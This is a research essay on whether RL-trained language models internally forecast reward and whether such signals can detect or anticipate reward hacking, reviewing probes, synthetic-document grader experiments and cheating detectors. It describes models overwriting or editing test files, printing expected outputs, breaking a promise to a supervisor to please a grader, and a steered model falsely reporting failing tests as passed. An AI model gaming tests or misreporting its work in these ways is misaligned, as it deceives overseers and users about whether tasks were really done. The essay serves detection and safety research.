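*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows what can happen when two features always occur together. The researchers used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall.

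When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The critic's value estimates were likewise much higher near the end across 950 images from different stages of the levels, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

They then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, so an agent seeking high value would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the agent ran through the wall and kept going in all 114 cases. The policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

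A language model and its critic could likewise learn different things from the same training. If closing lists usually follow the phrase "In summary", the model could learn to write lists while the critic learned to value the phrase. The critic's output would then be a poor guide to what the model had learned from reward training.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the policy's mistake much less common. Similarly, a critic might learn whether the phrase or the list earns the bonus if a small share of responses contain only one of them. Comparisons of language-model critics with rollout values, such as those by Kazemnejad, Li, Liang and Wang and their colleagues, don't test this, because their graders checked final answers and so had no quirk of this kind for the critic to follow.

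### Probing for the feedback a model has learned

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) looked for traces of the training reward inside the policy. They used PPO to train three models, of 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. A text's reward was the sum of its words' ratings divided by 5, limited to between −10 and +10. "Great", rated 3.1, normally adds 0.62.

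This reward is useful for studying quirks because it gives each word a known credit regardless of what the sentence means. For example, "great" earns the same credit in "not great" as it does on its own.

Marks and colleagues took the five layers that had changed most in training and passed their activations through sparse autoencoders. They compared sentences that differed in one word, such as "That movie was" followed by "great", "okay" or "awful". They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" as a positive label, and the distance between those for "awful" and "okay" as a negative one. They then trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the activations and checked its predictions against the VADER ratings.

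The probe hardly reproduced the order of the ratings. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.093 for the best of the three models and 0.042 and 0.023 for the others, and only the first was statistically significant. A tau of 0.093 means the probe put about 55% of word pairs in the right order. It was better at telling positive words from negative ones, giving the correct sign to 76% to 82% of the positive words and 84% to 92% of the negative ones. One word with the wrong sign was "precious", which has a rating of 2.7 but got −0.81 from the probe for one model.

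The errors were smaller for words that the trained model wrote often. The list example predicts this, since a model receives feedback only on the words it produces. But frequent words may also be easier to probe for other reasons, such as that the probe was trained on more examples of them.

In two further tasks, Marks and colleagues trained models by direct preference optimisation, once towards helpful and harmless answers and once towards toxic ones. Probes then separated texts that fitted the training from texts that did not with at least 99.8% accuracy. This is weak evidence of what the models had learned from feedback, because the two tasks favoured opposite kinds of text. A probe that detected only toxicity could score equally well on both if its labels were reversed for one of them. A model can represent toxicity without any reward training, just as it can represent the tone of a film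 review. Running the same probes on the original models would show how much the training had added.

Setting task-related features to zero lowered the average reward of one film-review model from 2.07 to 1.96 and of another from 1.95 to 1.69, but left the third at 1.43. Some of these features therefore help those two models write positive text. None of the measurements tests whether the models forecast reward, because the probe is applied to a word already in the text.

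Jiang and colleagues' experiment with favoured words comes closer to showing an internal estimate that follows a quirk. The preference pairs took the place of a reward model with one meaningless quirk, and the reading on the value axis rose when the favoured word appeared. But they did not compare the size of the rise with a known bonus, so the result shows only that the word had become a good sign, not that the reading represented a particular expected score.

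### Changing what a model has learned about its grader

A model can also learn about a quirk by reading about it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded double quotation marks in Python code and users wanted single ones, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Python treats both kinds alike, so the choice doesn't affect whether the code works.

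In early trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that other parties shared it. A model that adopted double quotation marks might therefore have been following the user's presumed preference. The reversal gives the grader and the users conflicting preferences, so the model has to follow one or the other.

Højmark and colleagues measured the effect in log-odds:

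Δ = logit(rate when the grader rewards the feature) − logit(rate when the grader rewards the opposite).

A positive Δ means that the model sided with the grader. To check the method, the researchers first trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The models' tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during the run. In comparisons that left the grader out, such as users against leadership, the averages stayed flat or changed less, so the rise can't be explained only by later models responding more to whatever the documents contained.

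The largest reported change involved honesty. The model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed this. The last column below is calculated from the rates.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Δ |
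|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Both versions broke the promise more often before receiving either set of documents than the early version did afterwards. Højmark and colleagues suspect the documents drew attention to honesty in general, whichever party favoured it. Such an effect would apply to both conditions, so the difference between them is more informative than either rate.

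In a second model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The models' behaviour changed with the information about the grader, so habit alone does not explain it. The experiment also shows a way around one limit in the list example, because the models followed the invented preferences even though no grader had ever rewarded them for doing so. A policy's value estimate could in principle include a bonus for behaviour that has never been rewarded, if the policy has been given text that describes the grader's bonus.

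Højmark and colleagues measured the models' actions but not their forecasts, so what the models expected is still unknown. A model could follow a general rule of doing what the grader rewards without estimating how much the score will rise. Researchers could test this by giving both copies the same code containing double quotation marks and reading a value probe in each. If the models expect reward for the quotation marks, the reading should be higher in the copy whose grader rewards them.

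According to Højmark and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) similarly used synthetic documents to instil beliefs about what reward models prefer, and found that models generalised to behave accordingly. This too connects knowledge of quirks with behaviour, but it doesn't show whether that knowledge affects behaviour through a forecast of the score.

Some evidence from activations suggests that models use information about the grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed unspoken awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In Claude Fable 5, steering against a representation of the grader changed behaviour and lowered the training reward. But a model may need to represent what the grader will run in order to write code that passes. Losing that information would lower the reward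 even if the model held no estimate of its score.

### Quirks that spread without a forecast

A policy can also learn a quirk without representing anything about the grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a boat in a video game that had no concept of a reward model. Training made the boat spin more often because spinning scored well.

The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, describes this process. It splits the change in a trait's average into a selection term, which depends on the covariance between the trait and success, and a transmission term, which covers changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next. For closing lists that are unrelated to quality, the covariance with the score is

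b · p(1 − p) = 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.048.

It is zero when the policy always or never writes lists, because list use then doesn't vary. The critic has nothing to learn about lists in that case for the same reason.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to features inside a model trained with GRPO on GSM8K. It follows three sparse-autoencoder features from layer 12. Initially, one correlated with high reward and one with low reward, while the third was a neutral control. Training moved a feature's average activity in the direction of its initial correlation with reward, although the size and course of the change varied.

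The trait scores in this test could not change during training, so the averages could change only because the policy came to write different responses, with more or less of each trait. A feature that correlates with high reward and grows during training may only be a sign that the policy now writes more of the kind of text that scored well, though it could easily look like a reward forecast.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to predict when explicit reasoning about reward should win out over simple habits. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes such reasoning more likely, and that enough variety can make it dominant even if it starts out very rare.

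An intuitive explanation for this is that reward models have different quirks, which Christian and colleagues found even among similar models. A habit of writing lists raises reward only with graders that overrate lists, while working out what the current grader rewards can raise it with any grader. If this explanation is right, a policy trained with a single reward model may have learned that model's quirks only as habits, and a policy trained with many graders is a better place to look for forecasts that change with the grader.

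Researchers disagree about how widely Højmark and colleagues' result applies. Meinke, a co-author of the study, describes current models as "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after its training on verifiable rewards. That training may not have produced the effect, or the invented documents may have worked less well on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues report that even their own models often failed to recall the invented facts in some coding environments.

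### A test with matched pairs

A direct test would use pairs of responses that are equally good and differ only in the quirk. One response would close with a list, and the other would make the same points in a sentence. People who do not know the reward model's scores would confirm that neither is better. Researchers would then compare the differences within each pair in the reward model's score, the critic's output and the output of a probe on the policy's hidden states.

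If the bonus is 0.3 and 80% of responses contain lists, the possible explanations predict different results. The table shows only the part of each estimate that comes from the quirk.

| What the estimate follows | At the prompt | After a list | Difference within a finished pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected score | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The average score for the prompt | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Quality alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
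| Whether a list is present | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Ordinary critics learn little beyond how well the policy does on each prompt, so they may well match the second row. The finished pairs would then show no difference, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the critic was free of the quirk. The researcher needs readings at the prompt to tell the second row from the third and the first from the fourth.

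For those readings, researchers need prompts on which the policy writes lists at different rates but its responses are otherwise equally good. If it writes lists 80% of the time on one group and 20% on another, the expected scores before the first token should differ by 0.18. A half-finished response that ends "The main points are:" allows a similar test, since a list is almost certain but has not yet appeared.

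Rollouts can check these predictions, but they need more than one response. If the reward's standard deviation is 0.5, the average of 256 continuations has a standard error of about 0.03, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.044. The step of 0.06 from the prompt to the list would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise in a single response. Averaging the difference over 50 responses reduces its standard error to about 0.006.

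The probe needs more care than the critic because researchers choose its labels. Hidden states certainly record whether the text contains a list, so a probe trained on the reward model's scores for responses with and without lists can learn the bonus from its labels even if the policy has no estimate of reward. To prevent this, researchers could train the probe only on responses without lists and then test it on the pairs. If its reading still rose with a list, the policy's hidden states would already represent lists much like other features that go with a high score. Running the same probe on the model before reward training would show whether the association was there from the start.

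A second training run should reverse the quirk, so that the reward model subtracts 0.3 for a list. An estimate of the expected score should then fall when a list appears. If the estimate instead follows quality, or a general association between lists and good writing, the effect of a list on it should not change sign between runs. Both runs need a policy that sometimes writes lists, and both critics should start from the same network, preferably not a copy of either reward model.

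Critics with a separate output for each reward would make the results easier to interpret. *Reward-Wise Value Estimation for Multi-Reward Optimization in Large Language Models* describes one network with several such outputs, called heads. If the total reward is the sum of the individual rewards, the total value is the sum of the heads. An ordinary critic's estimate of 0.74 could combine 0.50 for quality with 0.24 for a likely list, or 0.70 for quality with 0.04 for the list. A critic with two heads would output the two parts separately.

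The method improved critic learning and the trained policies on mathematics and on multi-turn search tasks. The paper also proves that the separate heads have a lower irreducible error, which is the loss that remains even with the best possible predictions. This does not imply that they forecast the total better. Suppose two rewards are always equal, and are both 0 or both 1 with equal chance. Each has a variance of 0.25, so the heads' losses add up to at least 0.5. The total is 0 or 2 and has a variance of 1, so a single output's loss is at least 1. Yet the sum of the heads predicts the total no better than the best single output does.

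Separate heads also cannot split a reward model's single score into its parts. If that score includes a hidden bonus for lists, the head trained on it will mix the bonus with quality, just as an ordinary critic does. Researchers would have to add the quirk themselves, as a separate reward of 0.3 whenever a response closes with a list. At every token, the correct output of the head for that reward would then be 0.3 times the probability that the response will close with a list.

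Even a clear result would not show that the policy writes lists because it predicts a bonus for them. To test this, researchers could use steering to lower the probe's reading just before a list would begin, and compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same size. If the policy relies on the forecast, steering should change how often it writes lists. Otherwise, the rate should stay at about 80%.

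## Whether a coming exploit shows in the estimates

A reward model's bonus for lists changes a response's score slightly. An exploit can determine the whole score, so it should change an accurate forecast of that score much more. If the forecast changed before the model acted, developers could stop the response. But honest progress also raises the expected score, and developers could not tell the two apart from the forecast alone.

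### Two chances of success

Suppose a model is writing a program that must pass a set of visible tests, and it can edit the test file. Partway through, it has a 0.3 chance of passing the tests and the same chance of writing a program that actually solves the task. It then decides to overwrite the tests. Its chance of passing rises to 0.95, and its chance of solving the task falls to 0.05. An accurate estimate of the graded reward rises by 0.65. The estimate could have risen by the same amount if the model had found the right algorithm instead.

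Researchers can measure real success with hidden tests, which the model can't read or change. The table compares the two chances in five invented cases.

| What the model has just done | Chance of passing visible tests | Chance of passing hidden tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing decisive | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Found the right algorithm | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Overwritten all the tests | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
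| Overwritten some tests, but left one that its program fails | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Written an honest program with a bug that the visible tests miss | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The gap distinguishes the successful exploit from the breakthrough, which the visible chance cannot do. But it does not detect the failed exploit, and it is as large for the honest bug as for the successful exploit. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) demonstrates this problem in three scripted episodes of an agent that reports on fictional deliveries. The agent behaves differently in each episode, but the score, true progress and gap are the same. The paper tells the episodes apart by repairing one suspected trick at a time, such as by restoring orders the agent left out, and scoring the result again. An attempt counts as a successful exploit only if the repair lowers the score.

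Nothing in a critic's training on the visible tests separates an honest success from a successful overwrite, because its target is 1 after both. Scores from reward models have the same limitation. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) examines responses that scored above 0.85 on a test of sycophancy, of which 32 were genuine and 74 exploited the reward model. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily, but a direction in the reward model's activations separated them clearly, so the activations contained information about the exploit that the score left out.

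As with the bonus for lists, an exploit that the estimate already accounts for produces only a small jump. If training has led the model to overwrite 90% of the time, its chance of passing the visible tests is already 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885, and deciding to overwrite adds only 0.065. But its chance of passing the hidden tests is 0.075, so the gap between the two chances is already 0.81 before the model overwrites anything.

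### The reward available without further reasoning

One method avoids the need for hidden tests by measuring how much reasoning a model needs to earn its reward. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the observation that using a loophole is often easier than solving the task. Their method, TRACE, cuts a finished chain of reasoning at several points, adds the markers that open the final answer, and has the model answer at once. At each cut, it estimates

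V_now(c) = E[R | first c% of the reasoning, answer now],

where R is the reward from the flawed grader. For mathematics, the estimate is the average reward of five sampled answers. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of V_now against c, so it is high if the model could have earned the reward early.

V_now is a rollout value for a policy that is forced to stop reasoning and answer. It is a behavioural estimate because it comes from sampled answers instead of hidden states. The forced stop makes it informative. Suppose one model solves the primes problem honestly 95% of the time, and another copies the answer from a leak in the prompt. Both have high ordinary values from the first token. If each has to answer a tenth of the way through its reasoning, the honest model will rarely say 18, while the copying model nearly always will. TRACE uses the amount of reasoning a model still needs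 as a substitute for the missing estimate of real success.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one mathematics task, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number, and some models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign before the result. In one coding task, the prompt included a solution that the model was told not to use. In another, the grader accepted any program containing the keyword "else". To label the exploits, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one, or removed the fault from the grader, and checked whether the model still succeeded.

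TRACE flags a response if its score exceeds the average for the model before reward training. The paper measures accuracy by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are exploits with the share of exploits that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, TRACE reached nearly 1.0 on mathematics and 0.6 on code. Larger language models given the same reasoning reached about 0.7 on mathematics and less than 0.1 on code. TRACE also exceeded 0.8 when only part of the mathematics data had a loophole. In that setting, another language model compared responses with high and low TRACE scores and identified that the problem numbers were leaking the answers.

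Anything else that lets a model answer early raises the score. Wang, Joshi and colleagues mention multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess, and models that keep reasoning after they have found the answer. If the original model already uses the loophole, the threshold will be too high. They also expect that penalising high scores in training would teach models to produce the exploit only at the end of their reasoning.

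TRACE judges a chain of reasoning after the model has finished it, so these results are about detecting exploits, not warning of them in advance. Researchers could calculate V_now while the model is still writing, but a high early value might only mean that the problem is easy. The method is also better suited to exploits that fit in a final answer than to those that take several actions, such as finding and editing a test file. For complex exploits, the paper suggests having the model wrap up its reasoning quickly instead of answering immediately.

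### A detector that may recognise the adapter

Hidden states are available at every token, so a detector that reads them can run while the model writes. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built one for Qwen, Llama and Falcon models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they fine-tuned two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. They trained the control adapter on ordinary instructions and answers, and the hack adapter on examples of reward hacking.

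Both adapters then answered the same prompts. Wilhelm and colleagues converted the hidden states into sparse-autoencoder features, reduced these to fewer dimensions, and trained a linear classifier at each monitored layer to tell the two adapters apart. The detector averages the classifiers' probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags a response if the average is at least 0.5.

To test the detector on unseen adapters, the researchers trained more adapters on mixtures containing 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a hack. Against those judgements, the detector's F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 for the mixed adapters and from 0.78 to 0.96 for the hack adapters.

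The detector's training labels record which adapter wrote a response, not whether the response is a hack. The two adapters learned from different datasets, so they may differ in style or length even in honest responses. The average reading rose with the share of reward-hacking data, but it would also rise if the detector measured only how much an adapter resembled the hack adapter. A high F1 does not rule this out. The detector scored 0.961 on Llama's hack adapter, but flagging every answer would give the same score if 92.5% of that adapter's answers were hacks.

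The same doubt applies to when the signal appears. In Llama, the reading was high early in the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. Falcon's pattern depended on the mixture. These patterns held for reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens. Because every token from the hack adapter had the same training label, Llama's early signal may be a useful warning of an exploit, or the classifier may have been recognising the adapter from the start. A fairer test would compare exploits with honest answers from a single model.

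### Attempts and successful exploits

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide that comparison in *HACKTRACE*. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems, with up to three rounds of writing code and receiving test results. In one setting the model could edit the test file; in the other the file was read-only, but the model could cheat by printing the expected outputs. GPT-5.4 labelled the shortcuts, and a human check of 305 examples found 97% agreement with the final labels.

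The prompts encouraged cheating. They told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version added that printing the expected outputs counted as success. With a neutral prompt in the read-only setting, shortcuts fell from about 22% of attempts to 0.9%. In the editable setting, removing only the phrase "by any means necessary" made little difference, and the model still took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts. The study therefore gives little idea of how often models cheat without such encouragement, but it provides many honest and dishonest attempts at the same problem.

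The researchers calculated an AUC for each problem separately and averaged the results over 239 problems that were not in the training data, so a detector could not raise its score by learning which problems lead to more cheating. The main monitor combined the model's hidden states during writing with simple features of the final code and tests, and reached 0.997 without running the model again. A detector that had the model reread the finished files reached 0.998. The best detector that used only the hidden states from writing reached 0.987. The features alone reached 0.985, so most shortcuts were easy to find once the files were finished.

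The detector that uses only the hidden states from the writing can also run before the turn ends. The table gives its AUC when it runs after only part of the model's last turn.

| Share of the last turn | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

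Jiang, Li and colleagues state that the results do not establish detection before the act. The detector's AUC was 0.89 after a tenth of the turn, but the model may already have started rewriting the test file by then. The percentages measure distance from the end of the turn, not from the first dishonest line. The detector also does not always transfer to new settings. Its AUC was 0.63 on another coding benchmark with a planted opportunity to cheat.

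The study's two sets of labels show how detecting an act differs from predicting its reward. One set marks every attempted shortcut, and the other marks only those that succeeded, meaning the program passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. In the editable setting, 2,478 of the test examples were attempts, but only 333 succeeded. A hidden-state detector trained on attempts ranked them above honest work with an AUC of 0.98. The same kind of detector trained on successes had an AUC of 0.97 for successes but only 0.65 for attempts, and some other detectors trained on successes ranked attempts below honest work. In the read-only setting, where most shortcuts succeeded, the choice of labels mattered less.

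In a control experiment that comes close to a value probe, the researchers trained a readout of the hidden states to predict whether the program would pass the visible tests. The readout predicted this with an AUC of 0.98. Its AUC for distinguishing attempted shortcuts from honest work on the same problem was only 0.35, meaning it usually scored the shortcuts lower, as an accurate forecast should when most shortcut attempts fail. Among programs that passed, the AUC was 0.45, which is close to chance, as expected when honest and dishonest programs earn the same reward. However, this comparison was possible on only 17 problems.

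A good estimate of expected reward can therefore be a bad detector of cheating, even when it uses the same hidden states as a good detector. Developers who want to discourage cheating need to detect the attempt, regardless of the reward it earns. Used as a training penalty, the HackTrace detector cut the cheating share of passing solutions from 82–91% to 1–5%. The pass readout also covers the whole last turn, so it predicts the result of a finished program and does not show what the model was about to do.

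### Signals that rise before an exploit

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for an earlier signal without using examples of cheating. They had language models write short stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging code, went well or badly. The difference in average hidden states between the two kinds of story gave a direction they call task badness. They then tracked this measure on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict each other, so a program can pass only by cheating.

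In Qwen3.6-27B, the reading rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the hidden state's size over the ten turns before the model first edited the tests. In runs without cheating, it rose by 0.2 percentage points. The size of the rise separated 48 cheating runs from 48 others with an AUC of 0.77. No fixed level worked as a warning, because 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which others cheated. Gemma-4-31B showed a smaller rise on the same benchmark. In GPT-OSS-20B, on a different coding task, the reading was as high in runs that failed without cheating as in runs that cheated.

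High task badness resembles a low estimate of success, which would give a model more reason to look for another way to pass. But in the worked example, the reading does not behave like an accurate forecast of either honest success or passing. Honest success is impossible on these tasks, so a forecast of it should stay flat. The chance of passing depends on whether the model will cheat, so a forecast of the score should rise as the cheating approaches. Task badness rises instead, which would correspond to a falling estimate of success. A simpler interpretation is that the reading tracks failures so far. In a separate test, it rose with the number of failed attempts mentioned in a sentence and levelled off at about ten.

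After the cheating, the reading fell to 0.8%, near its level on solvable tasks, while in runs without cheating it stayed at 5.6%. An estimate of real success would not have returned to its level on solvable tasks, because the task was still unsolved. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also found almost no similarity between their direction and the value axis of Jiang and colleagues, possibly because the two groups built their directions differently.

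Steering against the direction reduced cheating on one task from 97% to 39%, a larger effect than steering against the "desperate" vector had. Doubling the steering strength stopped the cheating entirely, but in 13 of 20 runs the model then repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. A model that cannot recognise failure has less reason to cheat but is also less useful. Both steering strengths were far larger than the natural rise along the direction before an exploit.

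In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) come closest to measuring the two chances separately. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO on incomplete tests that had three known exploits. One was to return an object that Python treats as equal to anything. Throughout training, they showed the model the same finished solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and how it might be exploiting them. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5.

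High scores became common for judging correctness at about step 27 of training, for predicting the tests' verdict at step 47 and for explaining the exploit at step 103. Sustained cheating began at step 164. Linear directions in the hidden states, read before the model replied, distinguished high scores from lower ones with AUCs of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.85 for the three questions. The replies also predicted later behaviour. Checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time but often scored highly on all three questions were cheating 37% of the time 20 steps later.

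This is a real warning, but about a training run, not a particular response. The model was also assessing existing solutions, and the labels measure how well it explained them, not how likely it thought success was. A later experiment shows why such knowledge cannot predict single exploits. When Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the complete tests, cheating fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, while the scores for the model's replies hardly changed. The model could still describe the flaw in the old tests but no longer exploited it. When the old tests returned after 80 steps, sustained cheating resumed within another 22 steps.

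No study has yet shown that an estimate of expected reward can warn of an exploit within a response. The best warning sign so far is the modest rise in task badness in Qwen, which seems to track past failures more than future reward.

### Forecasting visible and hidden results separately

A direct test would use two value probes on the same unfinished responses. Researchers would take a policy that sometimes overwrites tests and stop its responses before the text shows any sign of overwriting. They would sample 256 continuations from each stopping point and run every finished program on both the visible tests and a protected hidden set. One probe would learn to predict the result on the visible tests from the model's hidden state at the stopping point, and the other would learn to predict the result on the protected set from the same state.

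Suppose the model in the worked example has a 10% chance of overwriting the tests. Its chance of passing is 0.365 on the visible tests and 0.275 on the hidden ones, so the gap is 0.09. If honest programs always get the same result on both sets, running the same 256 programs on each gives the measured gap a standard error of about 0.018. Using separate samples of 256 programs for the two sets would raise the standard error to 0.041, because random variation in the samples would no longer cancel.

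There is a complication if both probes use linear regression on the same inputs. Subtracting one probe's prediction from the other's gives exactly the prediction of a single probe trained on the difference between the two results:

(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy_visible − (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy_hidden = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(y_visible − y_hidden),

where X holds the hidden states and each y holds the results. The difference is 1 when a program passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones, which is nearly the HackTrace label for a successful exploit. Two probes trained on a policy's exploits could therefore amount to a behaviour classifier calculated in two parts.

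To keep the probes from learning what the exploit looks like, the researchers could train them on data in which nobody overwrites a test. The visible and hidden test results in that data would still need to differ, so some visible tests would miss bugs and others would reject correct programs. The researchers could then check whether the gap between the probes' forecasts rises before the model overwrites a test file. They should compare responses to the same problem, and the probes should outperform a predictor that reads only the text so far. Both forecasts should rise together when the model is about to solve the problem legitimately.

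A second test would make the exploit useless. Researchers would tell the model in the prompt that a protected copy of the visible tests will replace any edited file. If the model rarely tried the edit, they would write its first line themselves. A cheating detector should respond to that line as strongly as before, whereas the gap between the probes should stay near zero if they forecast results.
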